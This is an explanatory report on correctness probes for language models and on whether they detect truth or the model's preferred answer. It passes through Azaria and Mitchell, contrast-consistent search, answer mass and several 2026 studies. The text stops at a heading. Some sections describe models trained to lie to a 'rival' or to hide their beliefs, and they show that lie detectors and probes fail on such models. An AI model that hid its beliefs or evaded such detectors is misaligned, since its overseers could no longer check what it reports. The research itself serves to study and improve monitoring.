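# Correctness probes: do they read what is true or what the model believes?

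## What is a correctness probe, and what do belief and truth mean here?

A correctness probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether the model's answer is right. Researchers build these probes because language models state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as facts, so the wording of an answer does little to show whether it is right. The activations may carry information about correctness that a probe can extract. Many probes do separate right answers from wrong ones well above chance, but it is less clear what they detect. When a model answers most questions correctly, the answer it prefers is usually the correct one, so a probe that detected only the model's preference would look much like one that detected the truth. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose activations anyone can record.

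### Hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains, the model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

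A hidden state is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b, two older models from Meta, each have 32 layers, and their hidden states each contain 4,096 numbers.

Information moves only forward through the text. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the hidden state at "The" contains nothing about Canberra, while the hidden state at the last token can draw on the whole sentence. If the model computes anything about whether the sentence is true, the last token is the natural place to look for it, and most probes read there. Researchers usually choose the layer by training a probe at each of several layers and keeping the one that does best on held-out data.

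### Building a probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, set the pattern for supervised truth probes. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly by filling in sentences from tables. For example, a statement giving hydrogen's atomic number as 1 is true, and swapping in another element's number makes it false. They fed each statement to OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b and recorded the hidden state at the end. They then trained a small neural network to classify statements from five topics as true or false, and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b, where guessing would give 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, the probe's accuracy was only 56% to 64%, depending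 on the layer. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts the method to multiple-choice questions by scoring the question together with each option and choosing the highest-scoring option.

Most correctness probes are now simpler than this, and they judge the model's own answers instead of ready-made statements. The researcher puts questions with known answers to the model, collects what it writes, and compares each answer with the reference, either by matching strings or by asking another language model to mark it. A correct answer gets the label 1 and a wrong one 0. The researcher then runs question and answer through the model, records the hidden state *h* at the answer's last token, and fits

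p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, w·h is the weighted sum, *b* is a constant, and the sigmoid maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* so that *p* is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones, without changing the language model. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this formula to test whether a model's hidden states mark the correct option in a multiple-choice question. A simpler variant, the difference-of-means or mass-mean probe, skips the fitting and sets *w* to the average hidden state of correct answers minus the average hidden state of wrong ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that this is enough to separate the two groups, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) runs both kinds of probe side by side.

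The choice of training answers matters more than the formula. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using questions about people's spouses, books' authors, songs' record labels and products' manufacturers. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly when it picked the most likely token at every step, and used that answer as the correct example. For the wrong example, they sampled answers with more randomness until they got a false one. They reasoned, soundly, that a probe can learn to tell right from wrong only where the model has the relevant information. But the procedure also guarantees that the right answer in the training data is always the model's default answer.

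In this research, truth means agreement with a label. Levinstein and Herrmann stress that a probe learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only if the labelling is perfect. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the statement that humans have five senses, which is not unambiguously true. All three of their human judges rated as false a statement that Lima averages one hour of sunshine a day, although Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. Clean labels require settled, checkable facts, so researchers test probes mainly on claims that people can already verify without a probe.

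### Scoring a probe

Accuracy depends on the cut-off above which a score counts as "correct", so most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

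AUROC depends only on the order of a probe's scores, so halving every score would not change it. On OPT-6.7b's own sentences, Azaria and Mitchell's last-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 62% at a cut-off of 0.5, because it classified far too many sentences as true. A cut-off near 0.87, chosen on a separate part of the data, raised accuracy to 71%.

AUROC usually pools answers to many different questions. A scoring method can therefore get a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compare only pairs of answers to the same question. They point out that success on single statements could come from a representation of uncertainty rather than knowledge of the fact.

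### What the outputs already provide

Anyone who can see a model's token probabilities has a rival to the probe at no extra cost. The probability of an answer *a* with *n* tokens to a question *q* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Since products of many small numbers are awkward, researchers take logarithms and add:

log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

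Each extra token lowers this sum or leaves it unchanged, so the length-normalised form divides it by *n*. The two scores can rank the same answers in opposite orders. For example, a two-token answer with token probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a higher total probability than a five-token answer whose tokens all have probability 0.9 (0.72 against 0.59), but a lower average log-probability (−0.16 against −0.11).

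The probability a language model assigns to a sentence doesn't measure whether the sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b assigned "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of a longer, true sentence about water being essential. "The Earth is flat" also got a higher probability than a true sentence about a round, rotating world, presumably because people write it often.

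Length normalisation does not account for the many ways a model can express one answer, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Azaria and Mitchell observe that a single wrong completion can be more likely than any one correct completion, because the correct ones split their probability among more phrasings. Answer mass deals with this by adding up the probability of all responses that end in the same answer. Nobody can list them all, so the researcher samples *K* responses, counts the number N(a) that end in answer *a*, and uses N(a)/K as the estimate. If 13 of 20 responses say Sydney, 6 say Canberra and 1 says Melbourne, the estimated masses are 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05. With only 20 samples, the estimate for Sydney has a standard error of about 0.11, and an answer with a true mass of 0.01 will usually not appear. Self-consistency, a common way of improving accuracy,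 uses the same count to return the majority answer from many sampled chains of reasoning. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) notes that this takes tens of generations per question.

Output confidence is any score of certainty computed from a model's outputs alone, such as token probability, entropy or agreement among samples. These scores are the baseline for judging a probe, and even a probe with a high AUROC may add little to them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) found this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

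### What people use probes for

The most obvious use of a correctness probe is to flag likely errors. Azaria and Mitchell proposed that a system mark any sentence the probe scores as false, or replace it. A system can also decline to answer when the score is low. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on 614 held-out answers from a looped model, which runs the same layers repeatedly, and accuracy rose among the answers the system kept. If a system has sampled several answers to one question, it can return the one with the highest score.

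Some of these uses require more from a probe than others. A score that only tracks how hard the question is is enough for abstention, but it can't help choose among answers to a single question, since they all share the question's difficulty.

### Four readings of a high score

For the model that says "Sydney" 13 times out of 20, a probe that read the truth would score "Canberra" above "Sydney", while a probe that read the model's preference would score "Sydney" higher. The two probes would rank the answers identically on any question where the model favours the right answer, which a good model does on most questions in a typical test set. Telling the probes apart therefore requires questions where the model favours a wrong answer.

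A probe might instead detect how easy the question is. It would then give "Canberra" and "Sydney" similar scores but still achieve a good AUROC across questions of mixed difficulty. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt for 444 programming tasks. The probe predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Since the model had not yet written any code, the probe must have relied on information about the task and how likely the model was to solve it.

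The last possibility is that a probe detects surface differences between correct and incorrect answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe picked one of four sampled answers to each question. On the 39 questions with both correct and incorrect samples, it chose correctly 34 times, against 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times. Most of these questions had a sampled answer from which no result could be read, and avoiding it was often enough to choose correctly. On another pool of 32 questions, the probe chose correctly 27 times and the selector 24, a gap too small to be conclusive. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) similarly claims in its subtitle that truthfulness representations rely on "superficial resemblance". A property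 that correlates with correctness in the data, and so lets a probe succeed without reading correctness, is called a confound.

### Belief

In this report, a model's belief is the answer that its own distribution favours, whether or not that answer is true. For short questions, this is the answer with the largest answer mass, so the model above believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. This definition does not imply that the model has understanding or an inner life, but some philosophers and computer scientists would still object to the word "belief".

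Two of the best-known objections to the idea that language models have beliefs come from Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that a language model stitches word sequences together without reference to meaning, and Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that a system that only predicts sequences has no notion of truth or falsehood. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that both objections confuse a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies, and tracking what is true may similarly help a model predict the next token. For example, Azaria and Mitchell note that after a false sentence such as "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is more likely to go on to call the idea a misconception. This doesn't prove that models have beliefs. Some environments put little pressure on a system to track the truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann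 conclude that the question is largely empirical.

They are much less hopeful that probes can answer it. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA 30b and got 81% to 83% accuracy on a set of scientific facts. On negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. Better data might fix the problem with negation, but they argue that it wouldn't fix the general problem. On any set of statements that people can label with confidence, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, or being accepted by the scientific community, so a probe that detected one of those properties instead would pass every test.

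Their other argument concerns a probe's numerical output. A forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market could predict prices very well by reversing his tips. The predictions would depend entirely on the uncle, but they would not be what he thinks. Similarly, training rewards a probe for matching the labels, however it does so. An output of 0.9 is the probe's estimate, and the model may not treat the statement as 90% likely.

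Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turned these complaints into four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

- Accuracy: it should be mostly right on matters where one would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rephrasing, so that a high score for a sentence goes with a low score for its negation.
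- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work for cities, numbers and job candidates alike.
- Use: the model should rely on it in producing its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and watching whether the model's answers change accordingly.

Each criterion can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more reasonable it is to call it a belief. Training a correctness probe ensures only accuracy, and only on data similar to its training data. The other three criteria need separate tests, because a high AUROC doesn't show that they are met.

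Other papers are less strict about what counts as belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews the main philosophical theories, from those that equate belief with dispositions to behave in certain ways to those that require inner representations, and finds that almost all would allow beliefs in language agents. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks only whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its choices, and grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything. Even under a looser standard, beliefs are hard to measure. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide what they believed. Lie detectors look for statements that contradict the model's belief, not just for errors. All the detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted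 to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs.

The thin definition has its own weakness, because a model's favoured answer depends on the prompt. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false. The models took on the characters almost perfectly. Yet the training raised a truth probe's scores for those false claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the probe's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand, and they allow that their probes may track a statement's coherence or likelihood instead. Still, what the model said in character no longer matched the probe's scores, so a claim about what a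 model believes, in the thin sense, has to specify the prompt.

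## Why can a probe trained on correct answers end up reading belief?

Correctness labels can train a probe to read truth rather than the model's preference only on questions where the model favours a wrong answer. If the model favours the right answer to most questions, most of the training examples don't distinguish between the two.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 answers from a model, marks each one correct or wrong, and notes whether it is the answer the model favours for that question. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

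| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured by the model | 700 | 80 |
| Not favoured | 20 | 200 |

A probe that read only belief, and read it perfectly, would give a high score to the 780 favoured answers and a low score to the other 220. It would agree with the label on 700 + 200 = 900 of the 1,000 answers, so its accuracy would be 90%. The AUROC compares each of the 720 correct answers with each of the 280 wrong ones, which makes 201,600 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 700 × 200 = 140,000 pairs and lower in 20 × 80 = 1,600. The remaining 60,000 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (140,000 + 30,000) / 201,600, or about 0.84.

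Both figures look good, but the probe flags none of the 80 confident errors, which are wrong answers to which the model gives high output confidence. Every error it catches is an answer that the model didn't favour. Checking the probe's calibration wouldn't reveal the problem either. Of the 780 favoured answers, 700 are correct, so a well-calibrated version of the probe would give each of the 780 about a 90% chance of being right, including the 80 that are wrong.

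A probe that read truth perfectly would match all 1,000 labels, so it would fit them better than a probe that reads belief. But training can find such a probe only if the hidden states contain information about correctness beyond the model's preference, in a form the probe can use. If they don't, the best available probe is one that reads belief, and training on ten times as much data of the same kind would still produce a belief-reading probe.

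If the hidden states contain both kinds of information, the probe may learn a mixture. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, analyses this case with a simple model of the hidden state. Slightly simplified, and adapted to the example, it is

h = o·t + s·b + noise,

where *o* is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *s* is +1 for a favoured answer and −1 for any other. The vectors *t* and *b* are the directions in which correctness and belief shift the hidden state. (In Lu's version, *s* records whether the model, when asked, judges its own answer correct.)

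In the example, *s* averages 0.94 over the correct answers and −0.43 over the wrong ones, so a difference-of-means probe has the weights w = 2t + 1.37b. The 100 exceptions reduce the weight on *b* by less than a third, from 2 to 1.37. If *t* and *b* are perpendicular, the average score of a confident error is 1.37|b|² − 2|t|², and the average score of a correct answer that the model doesn't favour is the negative of that. The probe therefore ranks confident errors above these correct answers, on average, whenever *b* is more than about 1.2 times as long as *t*. Logistic regression can give *b* less weight, but it has only 100 answers to learn this from.

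The training pairs that Gekhman and colleagues used lack even those, because the correct answer in them is always the model's default answer.

The example is a worst case, and real probes can do better. On one collection of simple true and false statements, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found that logistic probes beat the model's own confidence for all fifteen models tested, even on the half of the items each model was most confident about.

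### The same problem without labels

Researchers met a more severe form of this problem when they tried to do without labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, worried that models trained on human text and human ratings would reproduce human errors, and looked for a way to extract knowledge that did not depend on anyone's answers. They turned each yes-no question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and trained a probe *p* on the hidden states to be consistent. For each question, the probe minimises

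[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from giving every statement a score of 0.5. This method, called contrast-consistent search, was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers across six models and ten datasets.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency doesn't pick out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can output 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then exactly zero, the best possible value. A probe that ends in a sigmoid can only approach this value. The proof doesn't show that training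 will find such a probe, but it does show that the loss doesn't favor a probe that reads truth over one that reads an arbitrary property.

In their experiments, training often did find something else. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model. The unsupervised probes' accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. When the prompt contained the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not be using any representation of what Alice thinks, because a probe could get the same result by checking whether two sentiment words in the prompt match.

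Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments. This is as expected, because a word inserted at random is unrelated to the labels and so can't help a supervised probe. But the model's favourite answer is related to correctness, so labels don't rule out a probe that reads it. Farquhar and colleagues also noted that it is hard to label the right thing, because there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

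### When two targets coincide completely

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a model whose system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival, using a two-letter code that changes on every trial. On ally trials, the true bit is always the same as the prescribed answer, so training a "truth probe" on these trials produces the same weights as training a "prescribed-answer probe". Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two possible labels *perfect aliasing*.

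On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true one, so a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. On those trials, a final-layer probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Someone who took it for a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to erase or hide the truth, but a new probe trained on both ally and rival trials recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000.

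That recovery is weaker evidence than it appears, because the system prompt states the bit and the probe may just read a copy of it. The new probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. Jayabahu partly addressed the copying problem with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma-2-9B instructed to lie, the probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. However, this model lied on only some of the rival trials.

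Perfect aliasing doesn't determine which of the two targets a probe will follow. In versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B that had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, probes trained on ally trials still tracked the true bit, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu also compared two probes on a single prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on ally trials with that prompt and the other on ally trials with a different prompt. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Perfect accuracy on data like the training data therefore didn't show which target a probe had learned.

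An earlier experiment with the same ambiguity gave more encouraging results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. The models were Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer was also what the model was about to output, and tested them on Bob's.

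In the middle layers, the probes usually kept ranking answers by correctness even though the model's output was now wrong. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. Results in later layers were less predictable. Jayabahu's probes similarly read the true bit correctly at earlier layers and reversed only in later ones. This suggests that a probe is more likely to read what the model is about to say if it uses hidden states from layers close to the output.

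These two experiments show that a probe trained on aliased labels can still find the truth. But in both, the researchers taught the model to give wrong answers when it had the right one available. A model that answers "Sydney" because it never learned the capital of Australia may have no right answer in its middle layers for a probe to find.

### Answer frequency as a target

In ordinary question answering there is no rival to lie to, and the property most likely to stand in for correctness is how often the model gives an answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used something close to this as a training target on purpose. They sampled ten responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups,

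H = −Σ p log p,

where *p* is the share of responses in each group. For the model that says "Sydney" 13 times out of 20, "Canberra" 6 times and "Melbourne" once, this comes to about 0.79 using natural logarithms. If every response gives the same answer, it is 0. They then trained a linear probe to predict, from the hidden state of a single response, whether the entropy was high or low. The training used no correctness labels.

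The models included Llama-2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. On new tasks, these entropy probes predicted errors better than probes trained directly on correctness, though not as well as methods that sample several responses each time. Kossen and colleagues had expected this advantage over correctness probes, because entropy is a property of the model and so should be present in its hidden states, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model. Their reasoning also suggests why a probe trained on correctness might end up reading the spread of the model's answers, which is easier to find. But a model that answers "Sydney" twenty times out of twenty when asked for Australia's capital has an entropy of 0, just like one that always answers "Canberra".

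Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a much broader claim in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that the linear directions researchers take to represent correctness, safety or social bias are organised by the model's own distribution over answers. They call the set of responses that end in an answer *a* its *answer basin*. The basin's total probability, m(a), is the answer mass described earlier, and the masses of all possible answers make up the *answer measure*. For free-form answers, the researchers estimate this measure from samples. For multiple-choice questions, they show the model all the options and take its score for each option's letter. They then average each option's score over different orders, so that a preference for "A" cancels out, and convert the averages into probabilities.

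The hypothesis predicts that the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered, reflects how concentrated the answer measure is. Yu and colleagues measure concentration as Σ m(a)², the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. For the model that favours Sydney, that is 0.65² + 0.30² + 0.05², or about 0.52. At the last token of an answer, the hidden state should reflect that answer's mass relative to the other answers to the same question. The same direction *w* should work for every question, giving the answer with more mass a higher average value of w·h.

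The tests used base versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. Given two new questions, probes on the prompt's last token picked the one with the more concentrated answers 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. This is decent evidence that some information about the answer distribution is present before the model answers, but it doesn't show that a correctness probe uses that information.

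### Same labels, opposite relation to mass

To test that, Yu and colleagues varied the relation between correctness and mass in the training data. Each training example paired a correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question. For the Align set, they chose the pairs in which the correct answer's mass exceeded the wrong answer's by the most, and for the Conflict set, those in which the wrong answer's mass exceeded the correct answer's by the most. The correct answer had the positive label in both sets. If correctness alone shaped what a probe learned, the two sets should have produced similar probes.

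Each probe then scored every option for the same set of new questions, and its highest-scoring option counted as its choice. The baseline chose the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token. Yu and colleagues ran this test on the four models and three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social bias), and SafetyBench (safety knowledge). In all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the Align probe chose correctly more often than the baseline, and the Conflict probe did so less often.

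Yu and colleagues took 80 pairs of answers from each set and averaged the difference between the correct and wrong answers' hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, the Align and Conflict averages pointed in nearly opposite directions when projected onto a plane, although both were calculated as correct minus wrong.

They also intervened in Gemma-3-4B by adding a vector built to favour correct answers to the hidden states as the model scored each option. The vector favoured whichever answer already had more probability mass, even when that answer was wrong, so it seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference. This goes beyond correlation, but the main test covered only one model and two benchmarks.

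### Probes trained only on wrong answers

Yu and colleagues then removed correct answers from the training data entirely. From each of 100 questions they took the wrong answer with the most mass and the wrong answer with the least, and trained a probe to score the one with more mass higher. They tested it on all 1,165 four-option questions in the ARC-Challenge test set:

| Model | Average log-probability | Probe trained on wrong answers |
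|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

The figures are the share of questions on which the highest-scoring option was correct. On SafetyBench the probes also beat the baseline for all four models, by 5 to 15 percentage points. A probe can therefore get good at choosing correct answers without being trained on any, provided it learns to read the model's preferences and those preferences are mostly right.

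The 28-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B is partly due to a weak baseline, though. The average log-probability comes from scoring each option's text without showing the model the other options. The masses used to train the probe come from prompts that showed all the options together, which is usually a much better way to find out which one the model prefers. A fairer baseline would pick the option with the most mass. If the probe only reads mass, it should do no better than that baseline.

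Someone who thinks the probe reads truth might also object that wrong answers differ in more than their mass. On a question about why metal feels cold, "metal conducts heat away from the hand" is correct, "metal is colder than the air" is wrong but plausible, and "metal is shiny" is irrelevant. A probe trained to prefer the plausible error to the irrelevant one might learn to detect plausibility or relevance, which would also favour the correct answer. The experiment shows that a probe can choose well without correctness labels, but the probe could have learned something other than mass.

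### How far the inference goes

The Align and Conflict results show that correctness labels don't determine what a probe learns. The results are weaker evidence that ordinary correctness probes read only mass.

Conflict training uses pairs from questions on which the model most strongly prefers a wrong option, which probably include trick questions and some with mistaken reference answers. Because these pairs were selected for their large gaps in mass, mass separates the two answers about as well as it could, and a weaker signal of correctness has little chance to influence the probe. An ordinary training set has smaller gaps, most of them in favour of the correct answer, so it should behave more like the Align set. However, the experiment doesn't measure how much of an ordinary probe's success comes from mass.

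The effect is also smaller when the model writes its own answers. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 step-by-step solutions per question from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths problems from GSM8K. In the aligned training pairs, the correct answer appeared about 108 times on average and the wrong one once. In the conflicting pairs, the correct answer appeared about 26 times and the wrong one about 102 times. When the probes picked one solution for each of 188 new questions, the aligned probe chose correctly 78.7% of the time and the conflict probe 70.7%, a difference of 15 questions. A probe that had learned only to prefer rare answers might be expected to do much worse, but these totals don't show how strongly either probe relied on how often the model gives an answer, because almost any choice succeeds when nearly all 128 solutions are right.

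In a separate comparison on GSM8K, Align again beat Conflict on all four main models. But for Gemma-3-4B, even the Conflict probe beat the baseline, so training on conflicting pairs doesn't always reverse a probe's choices. Most of the other experiments used fixed answer options. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that open-ended answers make it harder to estimate mass and to decide which responses count as the same answer.

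A more direct way to look for a separate correctness signal would be to balance the training data so that the model's preference no longer predicts the label. Lu did something similar with free-form answers, but measured the model's belief differently.

### What the model says about its own answers

Lu sampled eight answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The questions were either maths problems or about which actors appeared in films. For each question with both correct and wrong answers, Lu kept one of each. Lu then asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept the pair only if the model gave a clear yes or no for both. Lu took the hidden states from the end of each answer, before this prompt.

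This measures whether the model endorses an answer, not how often it gives that answer (its answer mass). The two can differ, since a model may give an answer only once in eight attempts and still endorse it when asked. To tell whether a probe reads truth or belief, we can compare its scores on correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe that read truth would score the rejected correct answers higher.

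Lu trained difference-of-means probes on one subject, using only the correctness labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight tests (four models, two directions of transfer), the probe tended to score endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones, with probabilities ranging from 0.57 to 0.87. Question difficulty can't explain this, because every question contributed one correct and one wrong answer to the training data.

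Lu then separated the two influences. To find the correctness direction, Lu took the difference between correct and wrong answers separately among those the model endorsed and those it rejected, then averaged the two differences. This gives both groups equal weight, so endorsement no longer goes along with correctness. To find the endorsement direction, Lu averaged the difference between endorsed and rejected answers among the correct ones and the same difference among the wrong ones. On the conflicting answers, the endorsement direction predicted endorsement with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93 when transferred to the other subject. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, below chance in all eight tests. The contrast remained after Lu adjusted the scores for the answers' log-probability and length, so the endorsement direction must contain more than the probability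 of the text.

Under Lu's model of the hidden state, these low figures could arise simply because the directions for correctness and endorsement overlap, so they don't show that the hidden states lack information about correctness. A score along the correctness direction would then pick up some endorsement, which on these answers is always the opposite of correctness. A probe trained for the task could correct for the overlap, and Lu notes that the analysis does not cover such probes. There was also an exception within one subject, maths, where the correctness direction for Llama-3.1-8B ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The results come from answers that the model judged with high confidence, to questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so they don't show how common such conflicts are in normal use.

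### Following a probe through a conversation

If a probe reads something about the model's commitment to an answer, its score might change during a conversation even when the answer stays the same. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested this by training a linear probe on whether a model's first answers were correct and then freezing it. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 200 trivia questions. The user then either asked it to answer again, agreed with it, challenged it with a plausible wrong answer, or challenged it with the correct one.

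When the user just asked again, 81 answers were wrong both times, yet the probe's score for them rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 67 of these cases the second answer was identical to the first, so its truth had not changed, but the score still rose by about as much (0.40). When the user supplied the correct answer and the model switched to it, the score rose by 0.64. When the user talked the model out of a correct answer, the score fell by about 0.35. A probe that read truth would also show these last two changes, so the evidence that this one doesn't comes from the answers that stayed wrong. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps.

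Some of the rise could come from differences between the first and second turns that are unrelated to commitment, since a low score has plenty of room to rise. Tran's controls make this less likely. Probes trained on shuffled labels showed almost no average rise on Qwen2.5-7B. When Tran retrained the probe without the test questions, the score still rose by 0.32 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.39). The rise in score was also only weakly related to the rise in the answer's probability, so the probe was not just measuring that probability.

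Persuasion also made the probe worse at ranking answers by correctness. On questions it had not been trained on, its AUROC fell from 0.848 for first answers to 0.649 after the user had argued for a wrong answer. The AUROC of the answer's average token probability fell by a similar amount, from 0.852 to 0.630. But when Tran asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true", the AUROC was 0.852 before persuasion and 0.862 after. The probe's performance can therefore drop while the model still has some information about which answers are right.

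The result does not generalise well. When the probes scored questions from their own training data, the scores for persistent errors rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. On questions outside the training data, the scores still rose for Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, for Llama-3-8B. They barely rose for Qwen2-7B, and they fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4. For Qwen2.5-14B, scores fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed. Tran also did not intervene on the hidden states, so even for Qwen2.5-7B the link between the score and the answer the model keeps is only a correlation.

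## What happens when the model is confidently wrong?

Confident errors are the clearest test of whether a probe reads truth or belief. They are also where a probe is most useful, because token probabilities and repeated sampling already flag many of the answers a model is unsure about.

A probe can flag an error only if the model's hidden states differ from those it has when it answers correctly. They may well differ when the model has stored nothing about a person and guesses a birthplace. But if "Australia" appeared alongside "Sydney" thousands of times in the training data, the model may retrieve "Sydney" as Australia's capital in much the same way as it retrieves "Paris" for France.

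### How models recall wrong answers

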